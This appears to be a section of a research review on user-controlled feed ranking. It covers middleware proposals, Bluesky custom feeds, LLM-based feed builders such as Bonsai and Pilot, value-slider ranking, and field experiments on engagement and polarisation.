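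Kagi, a subscription search engine, gives each user similar control over their own results. From a menu beside any result, a subscriber can block the site, lower it, raise it or pin it to the top, and the choice also applies to later searches. Because each choice applies to one named site, Kagi doesn't have to infer what the user meant, as YouTube does after "Not interested". Kagi also publishes lists of the sites that its subscribers most often raise and block. Pinterest's many national domains have long ranked high among the blocked sites.

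Google's version, Preferred Sources, is much narrower. It began in the United States and India in August 2025 and lets people pick news sites to see more often in the Top Stories box when those sites have recent articles relevant to the search. People can't use it to demote or remove sites. In December 2025 Google said that users had picked nearly 90,000 different sources, and that people clicked on a site twice as often, on average, after choosing it. Some of that increase must come from showing the site more often, and people probably pick a site when they are already becoming regular readers. But the number of sources suggests that many people wanted something other than the best-known newspapers.

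### The case for middleware

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and a working group at Stanford University made the best-known case for middleware in 2020. They worried mainly about power over public debate. A company that decides what billions of people see could swing an election, whether or not its current managers want to. Fukuyama compared this power to a loaded gun left on a table. He argued that people may trust whoever is in the room today but shouldn't design a system that depends on that trust.

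The group saw problems with the usual remedies. Breaking up Facebook might only let another giant take its place, because people join the network their friends are on. Government rules for political content would shift power over it from the platforms to officials, and in the United States they would conflict with the First Amendment. So the group proposed leaving the networks whole but taking ranking away from them. Platforms would have to let outside companies and organisations filter and rank content for users who chose them.

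Zhou and colleagues list the benefits that later writers have added. A civil rights organisation could offer a ranking that reflects its concerns, a news outlet could add a layer of fact-checking, and parents could choose a family-friendly version of the same network. Competition would reward services that people like. Governments would find it harder to suppress speech, because pressuring one company would no longer be enough.

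The argument for middleware has become less dependent on legislation. Fukuyama returned to it in a 2024 report, *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, written with DiResta, Stray and others. By then Bluesky had opened its feeds voluntarily, and MySky followed. This shows that middleware can work on a network designed for it, but not that Meta could be made to open Facebook or that middleware would work as well there.

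### Objections to middleware

To rank a Facebook feed, an outside company would have to read posts that the user's friends had shared only with friends. Even if the user agreed to this, the friends would not have. Daphne Keller, a Stanford lawyer who supports such outside services, known as middleware, identified this privacy problem in 2021 as one of the hardest they face. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had earlier got data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a quiz app, because people who took the quiz could give access to their friends' information.

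Bluesky largely avoids this because its posts are public, but people don't necessarily expect their public posts to be reused for any purpose. In November 2024 an employee of the AI company Hugging Face published a collection of one million Bluesky posts for machine learning research, then withdrew it after an outcry. Bluesky later proposed a setting that would let users declare whether outsiders may reuse their posts. Developers could ignore the setting, just as search engines can ignore the file that lists which parts of a website to skip. Readers also give up some privacy, because the operator of a custom feed can see which accounts open it and when.

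The best way to let outsiders write rankings without sending them the data is to run their rules where the data is already held. Brave Goggles works this way, and a social network could do the same by running outside rankings on its own servers, though users would have to trust the platform to run them faithfully. Alternatively, the ranking software could run on the user's own device and see only what the user can already see, but then it could only reorder what the platform had sent. Both approaches give an outside author less freedom than Bluesky does.

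Somebody has to pay for the computing power needed to analyse every post on a network. Running all of MySky's software costs thousands of dollars a month. One developer whose tool hosts thousands of Bluesky feeds told Zhou and colleagues that donations from about 150 supporters no longer covered the servers. Advertising has helped only a little at best. The creator of one of the largest news feeds, in which about 2% of posts are ads, estimated earning $2,000 to $3,000 over the past year and gave roughly half of it away.

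But a good feed doesn't have to be expensive. According to Willison, For You runs on a gaming computer in its creator's living room. It keeps 90 days of data in about 419 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary drive. A gaming computer is enough because the feed compares likes and doesn't have to run a language model on each post. Builders who want something more elaborate can use MySky's infrastructure instead of running their own.

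Sharing infrastructure saves money, but it brings back some of the concentration that middleware was supposed to end. In 2024 a single tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of Bluesky's custom feeds, so most of them would have disappeared if it had shut down. Facebook's users outnumber Bluesky's monthly active accounts by about a hundred to one or more, so a ranking service for Facebook would probably need paying customers or a share of the platform's advertising revenue.

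After three years, most custom feeds have almost no audience, and Bluesky itself is shrinking. Lagidze (2026), in *Bluesky lost half its active users*, cites estimates that its mobile app fell from 22.1 million monthly users at the end of 2024 to 10.7 million in the spring of 2026. The popular feeds also differ somewhat from what early advocates envisioned. Zhou and colleagues observe that For You, a feed personalised from users' behaviour, resembles the centralised systems it was meant to replace. Many people seem to prefer a good automatic feed to choosing among a hundred thousand.

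The fall in users is weak evidence about custom feeds, because people leave a social network for many reasons, above all because other people have left. Individual feeds also get little use partly because the app does little to promote them. Switching to For You takes only one decision, but it still replaces the company's ranking with one whose method can be explained in three sentences.

Supporters also argue that an alternative can matter before it becomes popular. Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, said of GreenEarth that a working example puts pressure on X and other companies, because policymakers who know something better is viable can require it as a minimum. In an early sign of such influence, a Frankfurt court that ruled against Meta in September 2026 mentioned Bluesky as a network that lets users choose their content. *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological* (Hof, 2026) notes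 that the court wrongly believed Bluesky's feeds were purely chronological.

**Like-minded enclaves.** If people can choose who ranks their news, they may choose someone who agrees with them. AllSides's two Goggles let them do this by picking left or right. Lagidze was struck more by how rarely Bluesky's remaining users seem to disagree than by its loss of users. Fukuyama and his colleagues accepted that middleware could reinforce like-minded groups, but thought this less dangerous than a single company's power over everybody, since groups with extreme views already find each other online.

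The similarity of views on Bluesky is weak evidence against custom feeds, because many of its users arrived together from X for political reasons and would probably agree with each other under any ranking. The usual alternative, a feed ranked by the platform, also does little to help people understand opposing views. X does show people posts at odds with their values, but partly because people reply to such posts, and exchanging angry replies is a poor way to learn what the other side thinks.

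A ranking can also favour posts that communicate across a divide, an approach called "bridging". MySky's constructive score is based on it. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a project that Stray worked on, tested alternative rankings with nearly 10,000 users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six months. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that one of the strongest approaches, which ranked bridging posts higher and toxic ones lower, reduced affective polarisation, people's dislike of their political opponents.

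That experiment shows that the technique can work on people who agreed to join a study, but it can't show whether the people most hostile to the other side, who have the least reason to choose such a feed, would do so. MySky weights engagement and constructiveness equally by default, which affects even users who never adjust the sliders, but only after they have chosen MySky.

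## Bonsai, interviews and value sliders: helping people say what they want to see

MySky's sliders cover qualities that its developers picked in advance. Anyone who wants something else has to describe it, and most people leave a lot out. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who asked for live scores, injury reports and trade rumours and got a feed that was mostly about soccer. The participant cared about American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts, but hadn't thought to say so.

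The researchers call this the "articulation gap". They connect it to the illusion of explanatory depth, a finding from psychology that people believe they understand something in detail until they have to explain it step by step. Even a language model that follows instructions perfectly can't fix this, because users never give it the missing instruction.

### From a description to an editable plan

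One approach is to let people start with a rough description and correct what the system makes of it. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, built a tool that does this for Bluesky, which accepts feeds from outside servers. After the user types a few sentences, Bonsai works in four stages:

1. **Planning.** GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, turns the description into search words and looks them up in a database of about 1,800 existing feeds, lists and sets of recommended accounts. It also drafts rules about what to include and what to limit.
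2. **Sourcing.** Bonsai collects up to 100 posts from each source, going back four days. It then checks for new posts every half hour.
3. **Curation.** GPT-4o looks at each post, including any pictures, and either removes it or scores how well it fits the rules, up to a maximum of 10.
4. **Ranking.** Bonsai orders the remaining posts by relevance, popularity and recency, in proportions that the user chooses.

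The user can edit the plan before Bonsai fetches anything. In the paper's example, a feed called "Paw Paradise" draws on a feed about tuxedo cats and on searches for "cat" and "dog". One rule is to include practical pet care tips, and another is to limit sad or distressing animal content. Each rule has a strength, such as "prefer" or "strongly prefer" for content to include, and "show less often" or "never show" for content to limit.

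Like CTRL-Rec in its film experiments, Bonsai combines ranks instead of raw scores:

combined = w₁ × relevance rank + w₂ × popularity rank + w₃ × recency rank

Posts are sorted by a weighted average of their ranks for relevance, popularity and recency, with the lowest score first. A preset called "Balanced" weights the three ranks equally, and "Focused" favours relevance. Suppose GPT-4o keeps 200 of 1,000 posts. One of them ranks 5th for relevance, 500th for popularity and 600th for recency, while another ranks 180th, 200th and 100th. With equal weights, the first scores 368 and the second 160, so the less relevant post comes first. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the first scores 114 and the second 174, so the more relevant post comes first.

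Even with equal weights, popularity and recency can move a post much further than relevance can. The published algorithm ranks relevance only among the posts that GPT-4o keeps, so in this example those ranks run from 1 to 200, while popularity and recency ranks run from 1 to 1,000.

The editable plan also leaves out an instruction that GPT-4o receives in the prompt with each post, which is to assume the user wants a diverse feed and to let in neutral posts unless a rule excludes them. This may suit someone with broad interests, but users didn't write the instruction and couldn't delete it.

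Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Annotators compared 420 posts from 14 of these feeds with the users' written rules. They judged 70% of the posts relevant and 16% irrelevant, and thought Bonsai should have excluded another 7%. The study had no comparison feed, and the ratings don't measure how well the posts matched what users wanted but didn't write down.

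Participants liked being able to see a researcher's work without the same person's political posts. Some also enjoyed liking posts without worrying that it would change their feed. Participants could explain roughly how Bonsai had turned their description into a feed, and could usually connect a post to one of their rules. But they often couldn't tell which source a post had come from, so they didn't know which source to remove when something was wrong.

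Building a feed also took more effort than people were used to. Four participants kept improving theirs and thought the work was worthwhile. Five made a few edits and then left the feed alone. The other six were disappointed with their first feed, and either gave up or started a new one. One of them had asked for local people and for accounts that their contacts followed. Bonsai had no data on either but built a feed anyway, which the participant found overwhelming because everyone in it was a stranger. Telling the participant that the request was impossible would have been more helpful.

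Putting a preference into words can also be uncomfortable. One participant wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when the people living through the conflict couldn't tune it out.

### Questions that bring out the missing rules

Bonsai's users still had to notice what their descriptions lacked. Popowski's team had a language model, GPT-5, interview people instead. It asked one question at a time, first about the feed's purpose, then about topics, and finally about qualities such as tone. After each answer, the user marked the preference as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. Once the model had enough information, it wrote a set of rules, which the user could correct.

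One participant began with "I want to see posts that inform me" and mentioned current events and their community. The model generated a question about which city or region "my community" meant. The participant answered northeast Ohio and marked this as preferred. The final rules described a calm, neutral feed of local events that prioritized weather, the economy, new businesses, road work and community events. State and national news qualified only if it clearly affected the area. The participant liked the local focus and found less politics and fewer irrelevant weather alerts than in the feed based on the original description.

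The rules also specify how the model should score posts. For someone who had asked for "unbiased news", a report on a court case could score between 0.8 and 1 if it kept to verified facts, gave brief background and linked to a reputable source. The same report with little background would get between 0.5 and 0.7. A rumour presented as fact would get 0.

GPT-5 first removes clearly irrelevant posts, then scores the rest. When Popowski and colleagues tried doing both at once, posts on excluded topics could still score highly because they met the other criteria.

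The researchers tested the interview with 400 American X users recruited online. Everyone wrote a description of a feed. Half then had the interview, and the other half wrote a second description using tips that covered the same topics. Participants saw the feeds from their first and second attempts side by side, each with 20 posts from a fixed Bluesky collection.

| Preference | After the interview | After the written tips |
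| --- | --- | --- |
| Second feed | 48% | 33% |
| Neither | 23% | 37% |
| First feed | 29% | 28% |

Participants preferred the interview feed by a statistically significant margin, while the written tips made no reliable difference. Many people who got the tips barely changed their description. The interview raised the share of posts participants liked from 50% to 56% and cut the share they disliked from 28% to 22%. In a feed of 20 posts, that is about one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked.

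Participants may have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had put more work into it. The interview also seems to have made people pickier, since those who had it rated the posts in their first feed lower than the other group did. The questions may have helped them realise what they wanted, or given them new complaints.

The model's suggestions also influenced the answers. Participants often repeated its examples and sometimes pasted them in. Someone who has never thought about humour in news posts will probably still pick an answer if asked whether light snark is acceptable. That passing choice can then be recorded in the final rules as a real preference, and the three strength levels only partly prevent this.

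Too many preferences can also make a feed worse. Some people who preferred their first feed found the second repetitive. One Star Wars fan got fewer Star Wars posts after the interview, although both descriptions included Star Wars. The collection had only 20,000 posts, and the added preferences apparently diluted the one that mattered most. An interviewer that could check which posts were available might have warned the user before adding another preference.

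### Buttons, rules and sentences in one feed

Most people probably don't want to use only a button, a filter or a conversation for every purpose. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) combined several kinds of control in a modified Bluesky app to find out which ones people used for which purposes. Seven people tried an early version, and ten compared three levels of a later version in sessions of about 75 minutes.

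The simplest level had buttons on each post for four degrees of preference. The middle level added keyword and author filters, a box for typed requests and an editable list of recorded preferences. The fullest level also had rules that match by meaning, numerical weights, clickable topic labels within posts, explanations and a history that users could roll back. A language model labels posts and suggests rules, but a fixed formula ranks the posts. Nothing from a typed request takes effect until the user accepts it.

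Each control had its own use and its own way of failing:

| Control | Mainly useful for | Example of a problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buttons on posts | Small corrections while reading | A user rejected posts in a language they couldn't read, and Pilot inferred that they disliked art and design |
| Keyword filters | Removing something entirely | Excluding a dietary term emptied a user's feed |
| Typed requests | Setting up a feed or making large changes | A request for academic papers became the keyword "academic" |
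| Numerical weights | Matters of degree | Some users picked numbers at random |
| Topic labels in posts | Showing which part of a post matters | Topics don't cover genre or whether a source is trustworthy |

The topic labels were especially helpful because users didn't have to think of the right word. One participant saw a post labeled with both Elon Musk and podcasts, and wanted more of one and less of the other. With a plain "show less" button, the participant couldn't have specified which topic to reduce.

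When all the controls were available, most participants set a general direction with the broader ones and then made corrections with the buttons. Nine of the ten used the buttons, while only four typed a request. Some started with a sentence to avoid having to think up keywords, while others typed one only when keywords had failed.

Four of the ten participants found a simpler level of control more demanding than a fuller one. The middle level listed people's rules but didn't show what the rules had done, so participants had to scroll through the feed and guess. Six trusted it to interpret them correctly, compared with eight for the simplest level and nine for the fullest. But only one participant felt that the controls got in the way of reading at the simplest level, compared with three at the middle level and five at the fullest. These are small numbers, and everyone tried the simplest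 level first, so the order may have affected the ratings.

Quick reactions can also create work later. Goyal and colleagues use the term "preference debt" for the clean-up users face when stored rules no longer match what they want. One participant expected to spoil their feed by pressing buttons and to repair it by visiting the list of preferences every couple of days.

### Scoring posts for values

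A fixed list of values spares people from writing anything. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that re-ranks X feeds by 78 values. The researchers started with 145 values from six published lists, three from psychology and social science and three about online platforms. They dropped values that a model can't judge from a single post and merged those that tended to occur together.

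For each value, a language model classifies a post as expressing it strongly, weakly or not at all. In a check on 12 values, the model's labels for whether a value was present matched human ratings 81.2% of the time. In an experiment with 257 people, participants could specify their preferences more precisely with the full library than with the values from only one of the lists.

The researchers had to drop "Diversity of content" from their values because it describes a whole feed rather than a single post. Six of Pilot's ten participants wanted more variety or balance, but none could ask for it directly. One wanted about 10% of the feed to ignore their instructions. Scoring posts one by one doesn't produce a mixture, which is the same problem CTRL-Rec has with a request for "half of each".

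*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) used 19 values, which are easier to look through than 78. The 19 come from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones close together and conflicting ones opposite each other. For instance, caring for others conflicts with personal achievement.

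GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value. The user has a slider for each value, running from −1 (much less) to 1 (much more). For a post i, with a slider setting w and a score s for each value v, the total is:

score(i) = Σᵥ wᵥ sᵥ(i)

In the invented example below, the user has set caring to 1 and tradition to 0.25. The last two columns show the totals with achievement at −0.5 and at 0.5.

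| Post | Caring | Achievement | Tradition | Total at −0.5 | Total at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbours cook a holiday meal for a sick family | 6 | 0 | 2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| A charity breaks its fundraising record | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| A colleague wins a prize and thanks her team | 2 | 6 | 0 | −1 | 5 |

The post about the neighbours ranks first when achievement is turned down. Turning achievement up puts the charity post first, even though one other post expresses caring more strongly and another expresses achievement more strongly. Posts that combine several wanted values rank high because their scores for each value are added together. In the experiments, re-ranked feeds contained more of every value on average. Users may therefore get more posts with a message and fewer that are simply pleasant or odd.

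Another weakness of the scale is that it gives 0 both to posts that contradict a value and to posts that have nothing to do with it. Someone who turns up tradition will see more posts that support it, but the slider treats a post mocking tradition the same as an unrelated post.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognise feeds ranked by their values. In the first experiment, 141 participants saw two versions of their own X feed, one in X's order and the other ranked by a value they held strongly. They identified the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In the second, 250 participants set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one.

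Assuming participants guessed at random when they saw no difference, they truly recognised their feed in about 45% of trials with one slider and 23% with several. The sliders did change the feed, since its order had almost nothing in common with X's. But users who can't recognise the effect of their settings will struggle to correct them. The experiments also mainly measured recognition and workload, rather than whether people wanted to read the feed.

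### An editable log of instructions

A white paper by Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026), *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, proposes combining typed requests with something like a slider. A user could type "show me more posts about PEPFAR", the American programme against HIV and AIDS abroad. The settings would keep a log of these instructions so that the user could change them later. Each instruction would have "up" and "down" controls for when the feed changed too little or too much.

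The white paper doesn't give a formula, but CTRL-Rec's could be extended so that each instruction rⱼ has its own weight:

score(u, i) = score_base(u, i) + Σⱼ wⱼ × v(u, i, rⱼ)

Pressing "up" would raise wⱼ for that instruction and leave the others unchanged. This could help with two problems that came up in Pilot. Users would only have to decide whether they were now seeing too much or too little of something, instead of choosing a number in advance. They could also find and delete old instructions before these piled up.

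It would still be hard to tell how instructions interact. Someone who asks for more posts about Congress and fewer arguments will often find both in the same post, and the final order shows only the combined effect of the two instructions. Cheng and colleagues say the main challenge is building a reliable ranking system of this kind. They present the log as a design idea and haven't tested it with users.

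### Who would do the work, and for how long

The interview study took participants about 40 minutes, including time spent rating 40 posts, and paid them $11. If its results held up in daily use, someone who read 100 posts a day would see about six more that they liked and six fewer that they disliked. That seems worth one interview if the feed stays useful for months, but not if the user opens it only twice. The experiment ended the same day, so it couldn't show how quickly the rules go out of date. Even Bonsai's longest trial lasted only 25 days.

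How much work people will put into a feed also depends on what it is for. One Pilot participant would put a lot of work into a feed of research papers but little into one about travel or food. Another said they would close the tab and open Reddit if social media began to feel like work. A Bonsai user who followed college sports spent an extra five minutes adding particular accounts, and said this sharpened the feed dramatically. Detailed instructions probably make most sense for a profession or a serious hobby, where users know what they are missing and can quickly tell whether a change has helped.

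The participants in the Bonsai and Pilot studies were unusually suited to the task, since they had volunteered to try new feed controls and most were academics or worked or studied in technical fields. Even so, only four of the fifteen Bonsai users kept refining their feeds. The share would almost certainly be lower on the large platforms, where few people use the controls they already have.

Not everyone has to build their own feed. A carefully made feed of news from northeast Ohio could serve many people who live there, and Bluesky already lets users share feeds. Others might only answer a quick question about why they rejected a post, as on Facebook. One Bonsai participant wanted more control but also "to continue to be lazy", and suggested a hybrid that would learn from both behaviour and instructions.

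Cost and speed are also reasons to expect a hybrid. Bonsai runs GPT-4o on every post for every feed, and the interview system took up to five minutes to build a feed. El Malki and colleagues expect a large platform to use language models mainly to work out what people want, and faster models to do most of the ranking. They also warn of "user agency theatre", in which a company points to controls that hardly anyone uses while ranking feeds much as before.

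## What happens to engagement when ranking follows stated preferences

A company has little reason to promote effective controls if they would reduce viewing time. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether users would be better off spending less time on a feed, because people scroll for an hour out of habit as well as enjoyment. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this problem mathematically.

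### A user with two selves

The paper starts from the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest wants more, but the guest may be hoping someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would be fairly safe.

In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and views items one at a time. Each item has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It remains interested with probability q after each item, so on average it wants 1/(1 − q) items. An item is worth v to the reflective self while that interest lasts, and nothing afterwards. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. On average:

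items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the session that the user wants, and the second covers the rest, when only impulse keeps them scrolling. If the net value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app.

The numbers below are invented. With v = 2 and W = 1, an item the user wants adds 1 to the net value and an unwanted item subtracts 1.

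| Feed | Items the user wants | p | Items viewed | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 10 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| Harder still | 10 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Too hard to put down | 10 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| More interesting | 19 | 0 | 19 | 19 |

An A/B test that measured session length would favor the third feed over the first, although the user gets a tenth of the value from it. The test also couldn't distinguish the third feed from the last. With the fourth feed, usage rises steadily until the user quits, so the company would get no warning.

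The platform in this model tries to make its users happy and goes wrong only because it treats their behaviour as preference. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a well-meaning outsider with the same data would make the same mistake. This problem applies to some extent to Bluesky's For You feed, which ranks by likes, though a like is more deliberate than another minute of scrolling.

Content that is hard to put down can also be good. Suppose that raising p also raises the value of each wanted item, by 0.4 × p. With p at 0.5, the user views 11 items and gets a net value of 11, both slightly higher than with the original feed. With p at 0.9, they view 19 items, but the net value drops to 4.6. So the best feed for this user has some pull, but much less than the feed that would win an A/B test.

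The model is based on the assumption that the reflective self's wishes are the user's real ones, though some of those wishes are short-lived. Still, a request or a survey answer at least gives the platform evidence it can't get from session length.

### What Twitter users said about their tweets

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension gathered the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

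Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets higher than those in the chronological feed, but only by 0.06 standard deviations (a unit based on how much the ratings vary). They rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. The algorithm's tweets were angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24. Reading them left people feeling worse about that side.

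The researchers then simulated a third timeline, based on stated preferences. Each tweet got 1 point if the user wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The timeline consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets out of the twenty or so, with ties broken at random. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement timeline, and they made readers happier.

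The drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side. The remaining tweets were less hostile towards the reader's own side but about as hostile towards their opponents. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between this timeline and the engagement timeline.

Because users could give tweets only three possible scores, many tweets tied. Milli and colleagues broke these ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random. This greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without giving readers more tweets from their own side. It also didn't make the feed worse by users' own ratings, since it only chose between tweets they had scored equally.

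Nobody chose the stated-preference timeline or scrolled through it, so the study can't show how long people would have stayed. The timeline was also drawn from only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. That pool may have contained few civil tweets from the other political side, which users might have welcomed. Earlier research on Facebook found the opposite, with stated preferences reducing people's exposure to their own group, but it defined groups by race or religion. People may avoid political opponents more deliberately than they avoid people of another race or religion.

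### Chronological feeds

Most of the evidence on time spent comes from chronological feeds, which use neither predicted engagement nor users' stated preferences to rank posts.

In the best-known experiments, academics working with Meta assigned Facebook and Instagram users to a largely chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected. The results, published in 2023, showed no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

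That last result may make the algorithm look better at limiting misinformation than it usually is. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a later critique, points out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, so users with the ordinary feed saw less misinformation than they would have at other times.

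Engagement also fell in the companies' own tests. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. In a Facebook test from 2018, time spent had fallen by only 3% after ten days, but it was still falling when the test ended. Again, the companies assigned the feeds, and people who choose a chronological feed might react differently from people who are switched to one.

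Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, came closer to studying that difference. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table gives the changes in percentage points compared with people who stayed on their original feed. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

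| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2* | −1.6 |
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7* | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5* | −1.0 |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4* | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7* | +0.2 |

Neither switch significantly changed affective polarisation, which party people supported or how satisfied they were with life.

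Gauthier and colleagues explain the lopsided political results partly by whom people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and users followed some of the activists who wrote them and kept following those activists after the algorithm was turned off. A chronological feed therefore retains some of the old ranking's influence. Users who switch to escape that influence may also have to review the accounts they follow.

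It is less clear that engagement responded more to switching the algorithm on than to switching it off. On a combined measure, switching it on had an estimated effect of 0.14 standard deviations and switching it off had an estimated effect of −0.06. The margins of error are wide enough that the two effects could be the same size.

Most of the people who used X more after the switch to the algorithmic feed had presumably turned that feed off at some point, since it was the default. Their behaviour favoured a feed they had earlier rejected. In Kleinberg's terms, they may have underrated the algorithm or found it hard to put down, and the extra use alone doesn't show which.

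### Moving hostile posts down

Other researchers have kept the platform's ranking and adjusted only part of it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this on X with 1,256 American users during the 2024 presidential campaign, and published the results in *Science* in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

The experiment lasted ten days, and feeds were left unchanged for the first three. After that, a browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the original feeds. The researchers randomly assigned people to have hostile posts moved far down the feed, to have extra ones added,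 or to see an unchanged feed. Participants knew the extension might change their feed but not in which direction, and about three quarters said afterwards they hadn't noticed any effect.

Moving hostile posts down made people about 2 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, while adding such posts made people about 2.5 degrees colder. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the survey after the experiment.

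The effect on engagement is uncertain. The paper's first version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reported no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. But people shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of what they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. If those differences are real, the like rate fell by about a sixth and the repost rate by more than a third. The experiment was too small to rule out a loss that a company would care about. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, an article on the published version, reports slightly less time on X and fewer likes.

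The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, whose work on bridging helped shape MySky, was much larger and longer. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report on 9,386 people who ran a browser extension until February 2025, some starting as early as September 2024. The researchers randomly assigned each person to keep their usual feeds or to get one of five alternative rankings, which the extension applied to Facebook, X and Reddit at once. Two rankings moved bridging posts up, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. Another added news from reliable sources. The remaining two replaced political posts, one with ones that defied stereotypes about the parties and the other with ones that a language model predicted both sides would value.

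Together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. On a feeling thermometer, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with an average rise of 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over recent decades. The effect is small, but the extension changed only desktop feeds, and people do most of their scrolling on phones.

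Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The paper's subtitle, which describes reducing polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", fits X better than the other two. If academics could rearrange X's feed for a social purpose and have people stay longer, X's own ranking wasn't maximising the time they spent there.

People also reported slightly worse experiences on the three platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. In the project's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray suggests this may be because the team had hardly tested the rankings on users beforehand, or because news about political opponents is unpleasant. The decline came mainly from the ranking that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. The ranking that moved bridging posts up and toxic ones down reduced polarisation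 by 0.042 standard deviations, with no significant decline in experience. It seems the best of the five for users, though the experiment was too small to distinguish it reliably from the others.

An eight-week experiment on Bluesky in 2024 had a more encouraging result. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 2,000 users to a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed, or a feed that held back toxic posts and posts from the most prolific users. After the election, people with the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

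The engagement feed contained far more moral outrage than the chronological one, but its users didn't post, like or share significantly more. It therefore may not represent the rankings at Facebook or X, which do increase use. A feed based on stated preferences might do worse on engagement against a large platform's existing feed than it did against this one.

### Assigned rankings and chosen ones

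In all these field experiments, the researchers chose the ranking, and many participants didn't know what had changed. The results show how people respond to different posts, but not what they would do if they could control the ranking themselves. Someone who has asked for fewer political arguments may be pleased that the request worked and stay longer, or they may notice every argument that still gets through and stop using the control.

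No large field experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reported how much time users spent after getting such controls. Meta's test of Shape Your Feed comes closest, because the company randomly gave some users tailored feedback options, but the paper doesn't report total time spent. The film study of CTRL-Rec had 19 participants and found no detectable change in how many films they marked as interesting. Goyal and colleagues compared feed controls in a study of ten people, but the sessions were too short to show any effect on habits.

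A proper test would offer a control to a random half of users and compare the two halves. Comparing people who use the control with everyone else would be misleading, since people who look for controls were probably different to begin with. The test would need many people because so few use controls. Suppose 3% of those offered a strong control turn it on and cut their time by 20%, about the loss on Facebook's chronological feed. If they had been spending an average amount of time, total time in that half falls by 0.03 × 20% = 0.6%. Dividing the 0.6% difference by the 3% who used the control gives back the 20% loss, as long as the offer changed nothing for those who didn't use it.

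The example also shows that a platform would lose little by offering a strong control that few people use. It would lose more if it made the same ranking the default, or promoted the control until a third of users had it on.

### Short-term losses and long-term retention

Companies do sometimes accept a short-term loss in return for keeping users. The workshop that Cunningham and colleagues ran collected several examples:

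- In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking purely by clicks and added watch time. Clicks fell at first, but more people kept coming back.
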